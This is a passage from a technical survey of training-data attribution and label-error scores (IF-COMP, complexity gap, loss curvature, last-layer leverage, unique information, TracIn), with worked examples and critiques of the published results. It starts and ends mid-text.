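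The penalty can also be too strict when the network is overconfident, as networks usually are on their own training pictures. Suppose the network gives "truck" a probability of one in a million on a training picture. The divergence on that picture alone would stop the refit from raising the probability above about 9%, even if nothing else limited it. Ng and colleagues therefore soften the probabilities before refitting.

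### From the proximal objective to a score

A classifier first computes one raw number for each label, called a logit, and then turns the logits f into probabilities. Ng and colleagues multiply the logits by a constant β before this last step:

p_β(y | x) = exp(β f_y(x)) / Σ exp(β f_y′(x)).

With β = 1, these are the network's ordinary probabilities. A smaller β brings them closer to equal. For two labels with logits 8 and 0, the first label's probability falls from 0.9997 at β = 1 to 0.502 at β = 0.001. The formula is the Boltzmann distribution from physics, where β is the inverse of temperature, so a small β means a high temperature.

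The rest of the derivation applies the influence function to the scaled loss, −log p_β. If g_y is its gradient for label y at the trained parameters, then adding (x, y) with weight 1/n shifts the parameters by about

−(1/n) G_β⁻¹ g_y.

G_β is the Fisher matrix from the previous section, computed with scaled probabilities and with damping added before inversion. The shift raises log p_β(y | x) by about (1/n) IF_β(x, y), where

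IF_β(x, y) = g_yᵀ G_β⁻¹ g_y.

This is the self-influence the picture would have with label y. Ng and colleagues call it a Boltzmann influence function. At β = 1 it equals ordinary self-influence.

A small change in the logarithm of a probability changes the probability by that amount times the probability itself. The refitted probability of label y is therefore approximately

p_β(y | x) × (1 + IF_β(x, y)/n).

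Adding these up over the labels gives 1 plus the average of IF_β/n, weighted by the network's own scaled probabilities. The parametric complexity is the logarithm of this sum. Since log(1 + u) is close to u for small u, Ng and colleagues simplify it to

(1/n) Σ p_β(y′ | x) IF_β(x, y′).

IF-COMP adds this average to the error on the recorded label. For a training picture, the error is just the trained network's loss, because the picture and that label were in the training data. For a picture without a label, the score is the parametric complexity alone.

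### A two-class example

Suppose a network gives a picture's first label a probability of 0.9 and its second 0.1, with β = 1 and 10,000 training examples. Suppose too that the picture's self-influence is 50 with the first label. The network's error is 0.1 for the first label and 0.9 for the second. The gradient is proportional to this error and self-influence is proportional to its square, so self-influence with the second label would be 81 times as large, or 4,050.

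| | First label | Second label |
|---|---|---|
| Probability | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| Self-influence | 50 | 4,050 |
| Estimated probability after refitting | 0.9045 | 0.1405 |
| pNML probability | 0.866 | 0.134 |
| Error of the trained network | 0.105 | 2.303 |
| Parametric complexity | 0.045 | 0.045 |
| IF-COMP score | 0.15 | 2.35 |

The weighted average of the self-influences is 0.9 × 50 + 0.1 × 4,050 = 450, and dividing by 10,000 gives a parametric complexity of 0.045. The second label contributes 405 of the 450, even though the network gives it a probability of only 0.1. The refitted probabilities add up to 1.045, and dividing each one by this sum gives the pNML probabilities.

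The picture's IF-COMP score is about 0.15 if it is in the training set with the first label and about 2.35 if it is there with the second. Nearly all of the difference comes from the error. The parametric complexity matters more when the network has memorised the labels, because the error is then close to zero whether a label is right or wrong.

### What β changes

With two classes, the average self-influence simplifies to p(1 − p)k, where p is the scaled probability of either label. The factor k, which was 5,000 in the example, measures how easily the network could change the difference between the two logits. Suppose a second picture has the same k, but the network gives its first label a probability of 0.999. At β = 1, p(1 − p) is 0.09 for the first picture and about 0.001 for the second, so the second picture's parametric complexity is 90 times smaller only because the network is more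 certain about it. At β = 0.001, p(1 − p) is almost exactly 0.25 for both pictures, so only a difference in k could separate their scores.

This may explain a result Ng and colleagues report from a test on human labelling errors. At β = 1, the parametric complexity behaved like the error and added no information beyond it. It became a useful second signal once they raised the temperature.

The same factor affects the curvature matrix G. At β = 1, a picture the network is sure about contributes almost nothing to G, so the few uncertain pictures determine most of it. At β = 0.001, certainty no longer matters, and pictures contribute according to how strongly their logits respond to the parameters. As β approaches 0, the divergence becomes a squared difference between logits. Ng and colleagues note that the resulting influence function resembles TRAK, another gradient-based attribution method.

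Scaling the logits also multiplies every gradient by β. The gradient appears twice in the self-influence, so this gives a factor of β², which cancels the β² in the curvature matrix, but the damping isn't scaled. Lowering β from 1 to 0.001 with the same damping is therefore like making the damping a million times larger. Ng and colleagues used damping of 10⁻¹² for ResNet-18. At β = 0.001, this corresponds to 10⁻⁶ on the unscaled curvature, still far below the 0.001 that Bae and colleagues mostly used.

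By contrast, with ten labels and β = 0.001, the scaled error is close to 2.303 for every picture. It drops only to about 2.293 if the recorded label's logit is 10 higher than the average of the ten. Differences of hundredths have little effect on the ranking unless the parametric complexity varies just as little. Ng and colleagues scale both terms in their formula, but their analysis refers to "log error" alongside "temperature-scaled parametric complexity", so it is unclear which version of the error they used in the experiments. At β = 0.001, the two versions could rank pictures very differently.

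The paper also uses the word "temperature" loosely. It calls β = 0.001 a temperature in one sentence and refers to the "extremely high temperatures" needed for CIFAR-10 in another. Temperature is 1/β, so β = 0.001 is a temperature of 1,000. The calibration tests are consistent with this, since the paper gives their temperature as 1.5 in one place and β as 0.66 in another.

No theory determines which β to use. To detect unfamiliar pictures, Ng and colleagues tuned it on separate validation pictures and chose 2 for MNIST, 0.001 for CIFAR-10 and 1 for CIFAR-100. They used the same CIFAR values to look for label errors. They suspect that CIFAR-10 needs such a small value because batch normalization, which rescales the signals inside a network during training, leads to very flat minima. That cannot be the whole explanation, because the CIFAR-100 network was also a ResNet-18 with batch normalization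 and needed no scaling (β = 1). A user with a new dataset would have to tune β on some examples whose status is already known.

### A share of the model's capacity

The parametric complexities of all training examples add up to a meaningful total. Each one is an average of gᵀ(G + λI)⁻¹g over labels drawn from the network's own predictions, divided by n. This product equals the trace of (G + λI)⁻¹ggᵀ, where the trace of a matrix is the sum of its diagonal entries. Averaging ggᵀ over those labels and over the training set gives G, because that is how the Fisher matrix is defined. The sum over the training set is therefore

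tr[(G + λI)⁻¹G] = Σₖ cₖ/(cₖ + λ),

where the cₖ are the curvatures in the different directions. Statisticians call this the effective number of parameters. A direction counts almost fully if its curvature is much larger than λ and hardly at all if it is much smaller. With λ = 0.1, a direction of curvature 10 counts as 0.99 of a parameter and one of curvature 0.001 counts as 0.01. The parametric complexity of a training example is thus its share of the parameters that the data actually pin down.

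The coin model has one parameter, and each of the 400 tosses has a share of 1/400, or 0.0025, which matches the logarithm of the sum found earlier. For the straight-line model from the previous section, if the noise has a variance of 1, the shares equal the leverages, which are 0.03, 0.13, 0.30 and 0.53. The self-influence of the point (4, 0) depends on how far its label is from the line, but the point's share would still be 0.53 if the label fitted perfectly.

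So a wrong label does not directly increase a picture's parametric complexity. At high temperature, the recorded label can affect that complexity only through the training that produced the parameters. IF-COMP can find a memorised label error this way only if memorising it left the network unusually flexible around that picture. Near-duplicates also reduce each other's shares. A second point at x = 4 would lower the leverage of the first from 0.53 to 0.35, whatever the two points' labels.

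The straight-line example also shows how accurate the approximations are. For a new point at x, exact refitting gives a parametric complexity of log(1 + x²/30), and IF-COMP gives the same value before its last simplification. This complexity is 0.03 at x = 1, 0.43 at x = 4 and 1.47 at x = 10. *Quantifying the Prediction Uncertainty of Machine Learning Models for Individual Data* (2024) derives the result for linear regression in general and finds that the regret is lowest for inputs along directions in which the training data vary a lot. The last simplification replaces log(1 + u) with u, which raises the value from 0.43 to 0.53 at x = 4 and from 1.47 to 3.33 at x = 10, so the simplified score is too high for points far from the data.

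For a point already in the training set, IF-COMP estimates the effect of adding a second copy with a new label while keeping the original. Replacing the original label instead would give a score of −log(1 − h), where h is the point's leverage. This is 0.76 for the point (4, 0), so the simplified score of 0.53 is too low by this standard. The difference is again largest at high leverage.

In a large network, the simplified formula can also exceed the maximum possible value of the exact parametric complexity. For CIFAR-10 that maximum is 2.30 per picture, or about 115,000 for all 50,000 pictures. ResNet-18 has about 11 million parameters, so the average estimate would exceed 2.30 if just over 1% of them were effective. Weak damping makes this more likely. If every value were inflated by the same factor, a ranking by parametric complexity alone would not change, but the full IF-COMP score would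 give parametric complexity more weight relative to the error.

### Accuracy and cost

Ng and colleagues checked the parametric complexity against actual refitting with the proximal objective. As in the retraining experiment, they used 60 test pictures with ten labels each, but this time they fine-tuned a trained ResNet-18 on each of the 600 pairs and recorded the final probability of the added label. On the CIFAR-10 pictures, the correlation between IF-COMP and the refitted complexity was 0.928. It was about as high on CIFAR-100 but considerably lower on MNIST, whose handwritten digits look least like the training data. On all three datasets, IF-COMP correlated more strongly with the refitted complexity than average gradient norms, ordinary self-influence or ACNML did.

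This is good evidence that the first-order approximation works, but not that the proximal objective is the right way to limit refitting, because the reference values came from the same objective with the same scaling. The sample is also small. Each picture has one parametric complexity, whatever its label, so each correlation rests on 20 pictures, and 0.928 is compatible with a true correlation anywhere between about 0.82 and 0.97. Correlation does not depend on scale, so the test would not reveal scores that are too high by a constant factor. All of the pictures also came from test sets, so the network had no chance to memorise their labels.

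IF-COMP requires one EK-FAC fit for the whole training set, then one gradient calculation per label for each picture. After the fit, scoring one picture on a single graphics processor took the following times, in milliseconds.

| Network and data | Gradient norms | IF-COMP | ACNML |
|---|---|---|---|
| LeNet, MNIST | 0.23 | 0.24 | 1.8 |
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-10 | 3.4 | 15.8 | 232 |
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-100 | 38 | 189 | 2,336 |

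IF-COMP was therefore 7 to 15 times faster than ACNML, which takes five optimisation steps for every label. At these speeds, scoring the whole CIFAR-10 training set would take about 13 minutes with IF-COMP and over three hours with ACNML. On CIFAR-100, which has ten times as many labels, IF-COMP took twelve times as long per picture. A language model chooses each word or word fragment from tens of thousands of options, so going through them all would be far too slow. A natural alternative would be to sample a few labels from the model's predictions, since the parametric complexity is an average over those predictions.

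EK-FAC may be a weak point, because it makes extra simplifying assumptions for convolution layers, which make up most of ResNet-18. *Better Training Data Attribution via Better Inverse Hessian-Vector Products* (Wang, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) uses EK-FAC to speed up an iterative solver that computes a more accurate inverse. The resulting influence estimates improved most on a convolutional network. The paper also reports that directions of low curvature contribute a lot to the quality of the estimates, which is an argument for the weak damping in IF-COMP. But the solver takes up to a few hundred steps for each gradient, and IF-COMP would need 500,000 separate solutions for CIFAR-10, one for each pair of picture and label, so the more accurate method would require far more computation.

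The pNML probabilities from IF-COMP were also well calibrated. On heavily corrupted CIFAR-10 pictures, confidence matched accuracy more closely with IF-COMP than with an ensemble of 30 networks. The parametric complexity beat 20 other methods at detecting pictures from outside the training distribution in four of six comparisons, but ranked in the middle in the other two, both on CIFAR-100.

Ng and colleagues published IF-COMP at the International Conference on Machine Learning in July 2024, with the same derivation and timings as in their preprint. Ng's publication list as of September 2025 includes no sequel. Wang and colleagues, who share a co-author with the IF-COMP paper, cite it only as an example of averaging network parameters. Ng and colleagues did this in their calibration tests, but the score does not require it. Most of the evidence for IF-COMP still comes from the people who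 developed it.

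## Other complexity scores: complexity gap, loss curvature and deep-network leverage

A model usually has to become more complex to fit a wrong label, because the label contradicts a pattern the other examples follow. If nine points lie on a straight line and a tenth lies off it, only a curve can pass through all ten. George and colleagues trace the use of this idea for finding label errors to work by Gamberger and colleagues in 2000, which scores an example by how much simpler the model becomes without it. Later researchers have measured complexity in several ways besides IF-COMP's, and computing their scores requires anywhere from zero to thousands of trained networks.

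### The complexity gap

Ki, Choi and Chung (2023), in *Data Valuation Without Training of a Model*, apply the older idea to neural networks. Their score starts from a table K of similarities between training pictures. After scaling every picture x to length 1, the similarity of pictures i and j is

Kᵢⱼ = xᵢ·xⱼ × (π − arccos(xᵢ·xⱼ)) / 2π.

Here xᵢ·xⱼ is the dot product of the pixel values, and the fraction is the probability that a neuron with random weights responds to both pictures. Identical pictures have a similarity of 0.5 and pictures with a dot product of 0 have a similarity of 0. With two classes, labelled +1 and −1, the complexity of the whole dataset is yᵀK⁻¹y, where y lists the labels. The complexity-gap score of example i is the drop in this number when the example goes:

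CG(i) = yᵀK⁻¹y − y₋ᵢᵀK₋ᵢ⁻¹y₋ᵢ.

A few tiny datasets show how it behaves. "Similar" here means a dot product of 0.9.

| Dataset | Complexity | Complexity-gap score |
|---|---|---|
| Two unrelated pictures | 4.0 | 2.0 each |
| Two similar pictures, same label | 2.3 | 0.26 each |
| Two similar pictures, different labels | 17.5 | 15.5 each |
| Three similar pictures, one with a different label | 23.5 | 21.3 for the odd one, 6.1 for the others |

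With only two conflicting pictures, the score cannot show which label is wrong. A third picture settles it by majority.

Ki and colleagues derive a shortcut that scores every example from a single inversion of K. It simplifies to

CG(i) = (K⁻¹y)ᵢ² / (K⁻¹)ᵢᵢ.

This score equals e²/v, where e is the error in predicting the example's label from all the others by kernel regression, and v is the uncertainty about the label that remains given the others. An isolated picture has a large v, so its score stays moderate even though the other examples don't help predict its label. A mislabeled picture among many similar ones has a large e and a small v, so its score is high. This fits Ki and colleagues' finding that mislabeled pictures usually score higher than unusual but correctly labeled ones.

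The complexity formula comes from a theorem that Sanjeev Arora and colleagues proved in 2019 for networks with one hidden layer. The theorem assumes a very wide hidden layer, small random starting weights, small training steps and a squared-error loss, with only the first layer of weights trained. Under these conditions, the total distance the weights move during training is at most about √(yᵀK⁻¹y), and the expected loss on new data is at most about √(yᵀK⁻¹y/n). A high-scoring example therefore raises both bounds. Each neuron in such a wide network barely changes, so the similarities between examples at the random start hold throughout training. Averaging over random starts leaves a formula that contains only pixels and labels, so computing it doesn't require training a network.

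Skipping the training does not always save time, because the time to invert K grows with the cube of the number of pictures. To handle many classes, Ki and colleagues label one class at a time as +1 and a random sample from the rest, up to four times as large, as −1. They repeat this with new samples and average the results. One run over CIFAR-10 took 1.2 hours, compared with just under an hour for TracIn and about five minutes for EL2N. On CIFAR-100, where each class has only 500 pictures, a run took one minute, compared with eleven for EL2N.

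Ki and colleagues tested the score for pruning by removing the lowest-scoring pictures, with the same share taken from each class, and training new networks on the rest. They could remove 40% of CIFAR-10 or 20% of CIFAR-100 and lose less than one percentage point of test accuracy, clearly better than removing as many at random. With a different network design, accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell quickly once about half of the pictures were gone. Their explanation is that typical pictures score low because similar ones remain, and heavy pruning removes all of the similar ones together. In the table above, the two similar pictures with the same label score only 0.26 each, but removing both reduces complexity by 2.3. A network already trained on ImageNet, a much larger picture collection, kept its accuracy with 90% of CIFAR-10 removed.

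How well the score found label errors depended heavily on the dataset. Ki and colleagues gave random wrong labels to 20% of Fashion-MNIST, a set of 60,000 small pictures of clothing, and looked at the one term in the score that depends on the example's own label. This term was positive for 98% of the wrong labels and 7% of the correct ones. On CIFAR-10 with 20% wrong labels, it was positive for 71% of the wrong labels and 21% of the correct ones, so more than half of the pictures with a positive term had correct labels. The full score found label errors better than TracIn did on Fashion-MNIST, but worse on CIFAR-100.

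The score's reliance on pixel similarity may explain its weaker results on photographs. Two pictures of clothing in the same position share many pixel values, but two photographs of frogs may share very few. A deep network learns features that represent the frogs similarly, but those features change during training, and the theorem requires them to stay fixed. Ki and colleagues leave a theory for deep networks as an open problem. They tried replacing the pixels with the outputs of a network's last hidden layer after ten epochs of training, which improved both pruning and error detection. This suggests that the trained network adds useful information, but this version of the score requires training.

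The original score is the same for every network trained on a dataset. It can identify unusual examples, but it cannot show whether a particular downloaded model memorised them.

### Loss curvature and memorization

Influence functions use the curvature of the loss with respect to the parameters. *Memorization Through the Lens of Curvature of Loss Function Around Samples* (Garg, Ravikumar and Roy, 2023) keeps the parameters fixed and measures curvature with respect to the image's pixels. Its score is the trace of M², where M is the matrix of second derivatives of the loss with respect to the pixels. This trace is the sum of the squared curvatures along M's eigenvectors, and it is high when small changes to the pixels sharply change the loss gradient with respect to those pixels.

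M is too large to compute for most pictures, so Garg and colleagues estimate the trace from random changes. They take a vector v with a random +1 or −1 for each pixel, shift the picture by a small step h in that direction, and record how much the gradient changes:

Mv ≈ [∇L(x + hv) − ∇L(x)] / h.

The average squared length of Mv estimates the trace. Ten random vectors per picture were enough, with h = 0.001.

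Garg and colleagues then average this value over every training epoch, or every fourth epoch for ImageNet. Their CIFAR networks trained for 300 epochs, so computing the published score requires a long series of checkpoints rather than the final model alone. The paper's claim that the method needs "only a single network" refers to a single training run.

A simple classifier shows why they average. For two classes and a linear model with pixel weights a, the trace of M² is

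p²(1 − p)² ‖a‖⁴,

where p is the probability of the recorded label. With the same weights, the value is more than 60,000 times smaller at p = 0.999 than at p = 0.5. Curvature therefore tends to disappear once the network is sure of a label, including a wrong label that it has memorised. IF-COMP has the same difficulty at β = 1. Garg and colleagues observed the pattern on CIFAR-100, where average curvature on the training pictures rose until the network began to overfit, around epoch 20, and then fell.

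The final model still retains some of the information. The 5,000 CIFAR-100 images with the highest memorization scores had above-average curvature at every epoch. Just before overfitting began, curvature at a single epoch matched those memorization scores as well as the running average did. A single checkpoint from that point may therefore be enough, but someone who downloads a finished model cannot choose when in training it was saved.

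The memorization scores in this comparison come from Feldman and Zhang's thousands of networks, each trained on a random part of the data. The score of example i is

P(correct on i, trained with i) − P(correct on i, trained without i).

If networks always label a rare picture correctly after training on it, but do so only 10% of the time without training on it, its score is 0.9. The scores are a useful reference because they measure the effect of training on an example directly, without a gradient approximation.

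Garg and colleagues report a cosine similarity between curvature and memorization of 0.82 on CIFAR-100 and 0.72 on ImageNet for networks trained with weight decay, a penalty on large parameters. They consider this a close match because each list of scores has at least 50,000 entries. That reasoning holds for numbers that are as often negative as positive, but curvature is never negative and memorization scores rarely are. Two unrelated lists of random numbers between 0 and 1 have a cosine similarity of about 0.75. Most pictures score low on both measures, which would lower this baseline, so the match may well be real. Still, a cosine similarity of 0.82 is much weaker evidence than a correlation of 0.82 would be. Garg and colleagues also chose h to maximise the agreement.

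Garg and colleagues' most useful finding was that high curvature picked out duplicate pictures with different labels, which memorization scores did not. When they trained without weight decay, 36 of the 60 highest-curvature pictures in CIFAR-100 belonged to such pairs, including one photograph labelled both "girl" and "baby". So did 45 of the top 100 in ImageNet. They suggest that Feldman and Zhang's networks had not trained long enough to memorise these pairs, and that removing random parts of the data makes memorization scores for duplicates unreliable.

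The definitions give a simpler explanation for exact duplicates with different labels. A network cannot be confident in both labels for the same picture, so the best it can do is give each a probability of 0.5. Curvature stays high for these pictures while it falls for almost all others. If each network trains on a random 70% of the data, then when one copy is in the training set, its duplicate is also present 70% of the time, and the network is then right about half the time. Its chance of being correct is at most 0.7 × 0.5 + 0.3 = 0.65. The memorization score cannot exceed this, so other pictures rank highest by memorization.

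Garg and colleagues also planted wrong labels and used AUROC to measure how well curvature detected them. With 1% of labels wrong, curvature reached 97.4% on CIFAR-10 and 90.9% on CIFAR-100. With 10% wrong, it fell to 92.9% and 84.3%. These last two scores were slightly below those of Confident Learning, which trains several networks and checks each label against the predictions of networks that did not train on it. Garg and colleagues recommend using curvature alongside other checks and do not present it as the best way to find label errors.

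### Leverage in the last layer

Leverage, which measures how strongly the prediction for a point depends on that point's own label, is easy to compute for a straight line but not for a whole network. Dorseuil, Atif and Cappé (2026), in *Assessing Per-Sample Membership Inference Vulnerability without Retraining*, avoid this problem by using only the last layer. This layer is linear in most classifiers, so they can treat the previous layer's outputs as the inputs x of a regression.

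The aim is to find the training examples most exposed to membership inference. The strongest attack in the tests, LiRA, trains many "shadow" networks on random halves of the data and compares an example's loss in the networks trained with it to its loss in those trained without it. The difference is how much the example's loss rises when it is removed from the training data, which self-influence also estimates.

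For linear regression with the squared residual e² as the loss, and leverage h, the estimates and the exact rise are

influence function: 2e²h
Newton step: 2e²h / (1 − h)
exact: e²(2h − h²) / (1 − h)².

The Newton step uses the curvature of the loss computed without the example, so it includes one of the two factors of 1/(1 − h) missing from the influence function. For the point (4, 0) in the earlier straight-line fit, the influence function gave 30% of the true rise, and the Newton step gives 64%.

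For a classifier with two labels, the influence estimate becomes

(y − p)² h / [p(1 − p)],

where y is 1 or 0 and p is the predicted probability of label 1. The leverage h is now p(1 − p) xᵀ(XᵀWX)⁻¹x, where X contains the last-layer inputs of all examples and W their values of p(1 − p). Dividing by 1 − h again gives the Newton step. With more labels, the error becomes a vector and the leverage a matrix, but the calculation is the same. All of these quantities come from the final model and the data, so both are one-model scores.

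Dorseuil and colleagues tested these scores on eight combinations of dataset and network. For each combination, they trained 200 shadow networks to find the 1% of examples most exposed to LiRA. They then measured what share of those examples fell in the top 5% by each one-model score, averaged over 16 separately trained networks. A random ranking would catch 5% of them. The table also includes a later test on ImageNet-100, a 100-class subset of ImageNet.

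| Data and network | Loss | Influence | Newton step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews, small BERT, all layers trained | 28.2% | 28.8% | 28.8% |
| Film reviews, larger BERT, last layer trained | 10.7% | 8.9% | 8.2% |
| House prices, linear regression | 12.3% | 13.2% | 13.3% |
| House prices, neural network | 52.2% | 75.5% | 74.9% |
| CIFAR-10, small image network | 53.7% | 62.2% | 62.8% |
| CIFAR-100, ResNet-20 | 23.5% | 35.2% | 36.8% |
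| Blood cells, last layer trained | 74.3% | 87.1% | 90.4% |
| Building energy use, neural network | 12.5% | 39.6% | 33.3% |
| ImageNet-100, ResNet-50 | 22.1% | 18.6% | 18.3% |

The leverage scores beat the plain loss in seven of the original eight cases, but two of those differences are smaller than the variation between networks. A third comes from the energy dataset, where the top 1% contains only a few examples. The other four gains are clear, and they are large for a score that takes a minute or less to compute.

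The scores caught only 13% for linear regression, even though the theory is nearly exact there. This is probably because few houses in that dataset are really exposed, so chance determines most of the reference ranking. When Dorseuil and colleagues looked for the most exposed 0.1% of houses, the top 0.1% by leverage score contained more than a third of them, while the top 0.1% by loss contained 6%.

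The failure on ImageNet-100 matters more for large networks. Some of the networks trained on it had reached 99% accuracy on their training pictures, and average exposure was the highest of any dataset. The scores trailed the plain loss by the most percentage points there. Leverage and loss ranked the pictures in almost the same order (a rank correlation of 0.91, against 0.59 on CIFAR-100), so leverage added little. Dorseuil and colleagues also had to approximate the curvature of the large last layer, which may have contributed to the failure.

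Dorseuil and colleagues also report that influence functions for the whole network did worse than the last-layer version and took over two hours on CIFAR-10 instead of 30 seconds. This is weak evidence against using the whole network, because their solver needed a damping of 10, thousands of times the values in most of the work described earlier. Damping this heavy can reduce self-influence to little more than the squared size of the gradient, and the size of the gradient did worse than the loss in most of their tests. A whole-network score with EK-FAC and weak damping could do much better.

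### Information about the weights and predictions

Another way to value an example is to ask how much information it gives the model that no other example does. In *Estimating Informativeness of Samples with Smooth Unique Information*, Harutyunyan, Achille and colleagues (2021) compare the weights w after training on everything with the weights w₋ᵢ after training without example i. They start from the Kullback-Leibler divergence between the two distributions of weights. If training is deterministic, each distribution is a single point and the divergence is infinite, however close the points are. They fix this by adding random noise with covariance Σ to both sets of weights, which gives

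½ (w − w₋ᵢ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (w − w₋ᵢ).

This is the smooth unique information in the weights. The choice of Σ determines which weight changes matter most. If Σ is the inverse Hessian, the result is proportional to Cook's distance, a 1977 measure of influence in regression. Replacing w − w₋ᵢ with its influence-function estimate then gives a constant times gᵢᵀH⁻¹gᵢ, so to first order the score ranks examples in the same order as self-influence.

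A second version measures information in the predictions. It is half the average squared change in the network's outputs on new inputs, divided by the variance σ² of the added noise. A mislabeled picture unlike the rest of the data might change the weights a lot but hardly affect other predictions, so it would score high on the first version and low on the second. The prediction version needs held-out inputs but not their labels.

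Harutyunyan and colleagues avoid retraining by treating the network as linear in its weights around their starting values. Under this approximation, the final weights have an exact formula, with or without any given example, so the score can be computed from the starting weights and the data. The approximation was accurate for networks pretrained on other data, but not for realistic networks starting from random weights. The method suits a company that has fine-tuned a public model, because the company can download the starting weights again. For a network trained from scratch, the final model alone is not enough to compute the score.

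Tailor, Felicioni and Ciosek (2026), in *A Bayesian Information-Theoretic Approach to Data Attribution*, do start from the final model. They score a group S of training examples by how much more uncertain the prediction for a query picture would be without it:

information loss = entropy without S − entropy with all the data.

A trained network gives one fixed output for each input, so it has no entropy of this kind. The method therefore replaces the network with a Gaussian process, a probability distribution over functions, and computes the similarities between inputs from the gradients of the network's outputs at the final parameters. The entropy then depends only on the variance v of the prediction, and the information loss from removing S is ½ log(v without S / v with all the data).

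In the straight-line example, ignoring a small term for prior knowledge, the variance of the slope is proportional to 1/30 with all four points and 1/14 without (4, 0). The information loss is ½ log(30/14), or 0.38, for every query. When the query is the removed point itself, this equals −½ log(1 − h), where h is the point's leverage. The formula doesn't use the label, so a frog labelled "truck" gets the same score as the same frog with the right label, unless training on the label changed the gradients. The parametric complexity in IF-COMP has this property too, but IF-COMP adds an error term.

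Information loss also handles duplicates better than adding up individual influences. Suppose there were two points at x = 4. Removing one would lose 0.21 and removing both would lose 0.59, more than twice as much. This makes the best group hard to find, because choosing one example at a time may overlook pairs that matter only together. Tailor and colleagues therefore offer a second score, information gain, which measures how much uncertainty S would remove if it were the only training data. An example adds less gain the later it is added, so choosing one at a time is guaranteed to achieve at least 63% of the best possible gain. The two scores agree when the assumed noise is large. The noise level is a free setting, which Tailor and colleagues tuned on held-out examples.

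In one test, they put a small black-and-white pattern on 1% of the CIFAR-10 training pictures and gave them wrong labels, so that the network learned to mislabel any picture with the pattern. For each test picture with the pattern, 50 of the planted training pictures were responsible for the error. The 50 training pictures ranked highest by information loss included, on average, 100% of these, compared with 6% for EK-FAC influence and 1% for Grad-Dot. But simply comparing the outputs of the last hidden layer found 98.5%, so the task may mainly reward measures of similarity.

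Another test compared how well the methods chose a small training set, using 500 test pictures as queries. Networks trained on 500 pictures chosen by information gain reached 35.3% accuracy, compared with 30.8% for a random 500 and 23.2% for EK-FAC influence. The older attribution methods all did worse than random selection, in large part because they chose too many pictures from some classes. Forcing equal numbers per class helped them considerably, but information gain stayed ahead. Information loss also did much worse than information gain, which makes sense because an example can be hard to replace without being useful in a small set.

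The scores in this section differ in what they measure and in the access they need.

| Score | What it measures | What it needs besides the data | One-model score? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complexity gap | Drop in dataset complexity without the example | Nothing | No model needed |
| Complexity gap on learned features | The same, with a network's features in place of pixels | One checkpoint, taken early in the published tests | Possible with the final model |
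| Loss curvature | How sharply the loss bends as the pixels change | Checkpoints from the whole run | No |
| Feldman-Zhang memorization | Change in accuracy on the example from training on it | Thousands of trained networks | No |
| Last-layer leverage scores | Estimated rise in the example's own loss on removal | Final model | Yes |
| Smooth unique information | Change in the weights or predictions without the example | Starting weights, plus held-out inputs for the prediction version | No |
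| Information loss and gain | Change in uncertainty about chosen predictions | Final model and query pictures | Yes |

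## TracIn and other methods that use several checkpoints or runs

Training changes a network's parameters in thousands of small steps, each using the gradients of only a few examples. TracIn, the method of Pruthi and colleagues, measures a training example's influence on a test example by adding up how much the test example's loss fell in the steps that used the training example.

### From one gradient step to a sum over checkpoints

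Suppose that training step t uses a single example, zᵢ. With a step size of ηₜ, it changes the parameters by

θₜ₊₁ − θₜ = −ηₜ ∇L(zᵢ; θₜ).

If the step is small, the change in the loss on a test example z′ is roughly the gradient of that loss times the change in the parameters. The loss on z′ therefore falls by

L(z′; θₜ) − L(z′; θₜ₊₁) ≈ ηₜ ∇L(z′; θₜ) · ∇L(zᵢ; θₜ).

Training on zᵢ lowers the loss on z′ when the two gradients point in similar directions and raises it when they point in opposite directions. The TracIn score of zᵢ for z′ is the sum of this product over every step that used zᵢ.

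The straight-line model y = θx shows that the formula is accurate only for small steps. At θ = 0, the gradient is −9 at the point (3, 3) and −4 at (2, 2). For a training step of size 0.01 on (3, 3), the formula predicts that the loss on (2, 2) will fall by 0.01 × 36 = 0.36. It actually falls by 0.344. With a step size of 0.1, the predicted fall is 3.6, more than the entire loss of 2, and the actual fall is 1.98. Steps in real training are usually small enough. Pruthi and colleagues compared predicted and actual changes in loss for each step of training on MNIST, using 100 test digits, and found a correlation of 0.978.

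Before the approximation, the TracIn scores of all training examples add up to the total fall in the loss on z′ over the run, which is not true of leave-one-out influences. TracIn also credits both examples in a near-identical pair for the steps in which they lowered the loss.

Most training steps follow the average gradient of a batch of b examples. There is no obvious way to divide the actual change in loss among those examples, but the approximate change is a sum with one term per example. TracIn therefore assigns each example its own term, which is the product above divided by b.

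An exact sum would require replaying the whole run to get the parameters at every step. The practical version, TracInCP, uses only the saved checkpoints:

TracIn(zᵢ, z′) ≈ Σ ηₖ ∇L(z′; θₖ) · ∇L(zᵢ; θₖ),

where the sum runs over the checkpoints k. This formula uses the parameters from the next checkpoint instead of those at the moment when the network saw the example. It also assumes that the step size stays constant between checkpoints and that every example appears exactly once in that time. In their CIFAR-10 experiment, Pruthi and colleagues used every 30th epoch of a 270-epoch run with batches of 1,000. Nine sets of parameters thus stood in for 13,500 steps, and each picture appeared 30 times between one checkpoint and the next. To save computation, they also used only the gradients of the last layer.

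The checkpoint version also loses the order of the data. The formula doesn't depend on when the network saw an example, or even on whether it did. Pruthi and colleagues therefore offer another interpretation, in which the score estimates the effect the example would have had if training had visited it at each checkpoint. They consider ignoring the order an improvement, because another run would use a different one. That makes sense for judging a dataset, but not for explaining how training produced one particular network.

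### Which checkpoints to use

Pruthi and colleagues recommend taking checkpoints while the loss is falling steadily, and taking more of them where it falls faster. The loss fluctuates at the very beginning of training, and after convergence the gradients are so small that further checkpoints add little. They also warn that using only the final model could give noisy results. On MNIST, a single checkpoint from the middle of training agreed with the full step-by-step sum better than the last checkpoint did.

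The highest-scoring examples can also differ between checkpoints. In the CIFAR-10 run, those at epoch 30 included many mislabelled deer and frogs, while those at epoch 150 included more mislabelled trucks, probably because the network learned the classes at different times. The weights in the sum seem to matter less, since weighting every checkpoint equally produced similar results.

Later papers choose checkpoints very differently. *Fine-Grained Traceability for Transparent ML Pipelines* (2026) uses three, all from points where held-out loss had dropped substantially. *Taming Hyperparameter Sensitivity in Data Attribution* (2025) uses the last ten epochs, the period that Pruthi and colleagues considered least informative if training has converged. For one language task, *Efficient and Accurate Causal Validation of Training Data Attribution* (2026) uses 100 checkpoints, five from each of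 20 training runs, and averages the scores over the runs. Its results therefore do not show what is achievable with checkpoints from a single run.

### Grad-Dot: TracIn with one checkpoint

With only the final checkpoint, the sum has a single term. The step size is the same for every example and does not affect the ranking, which leaves

Grad-Dot(zᵢ, z′) = g′ · gᵢ,

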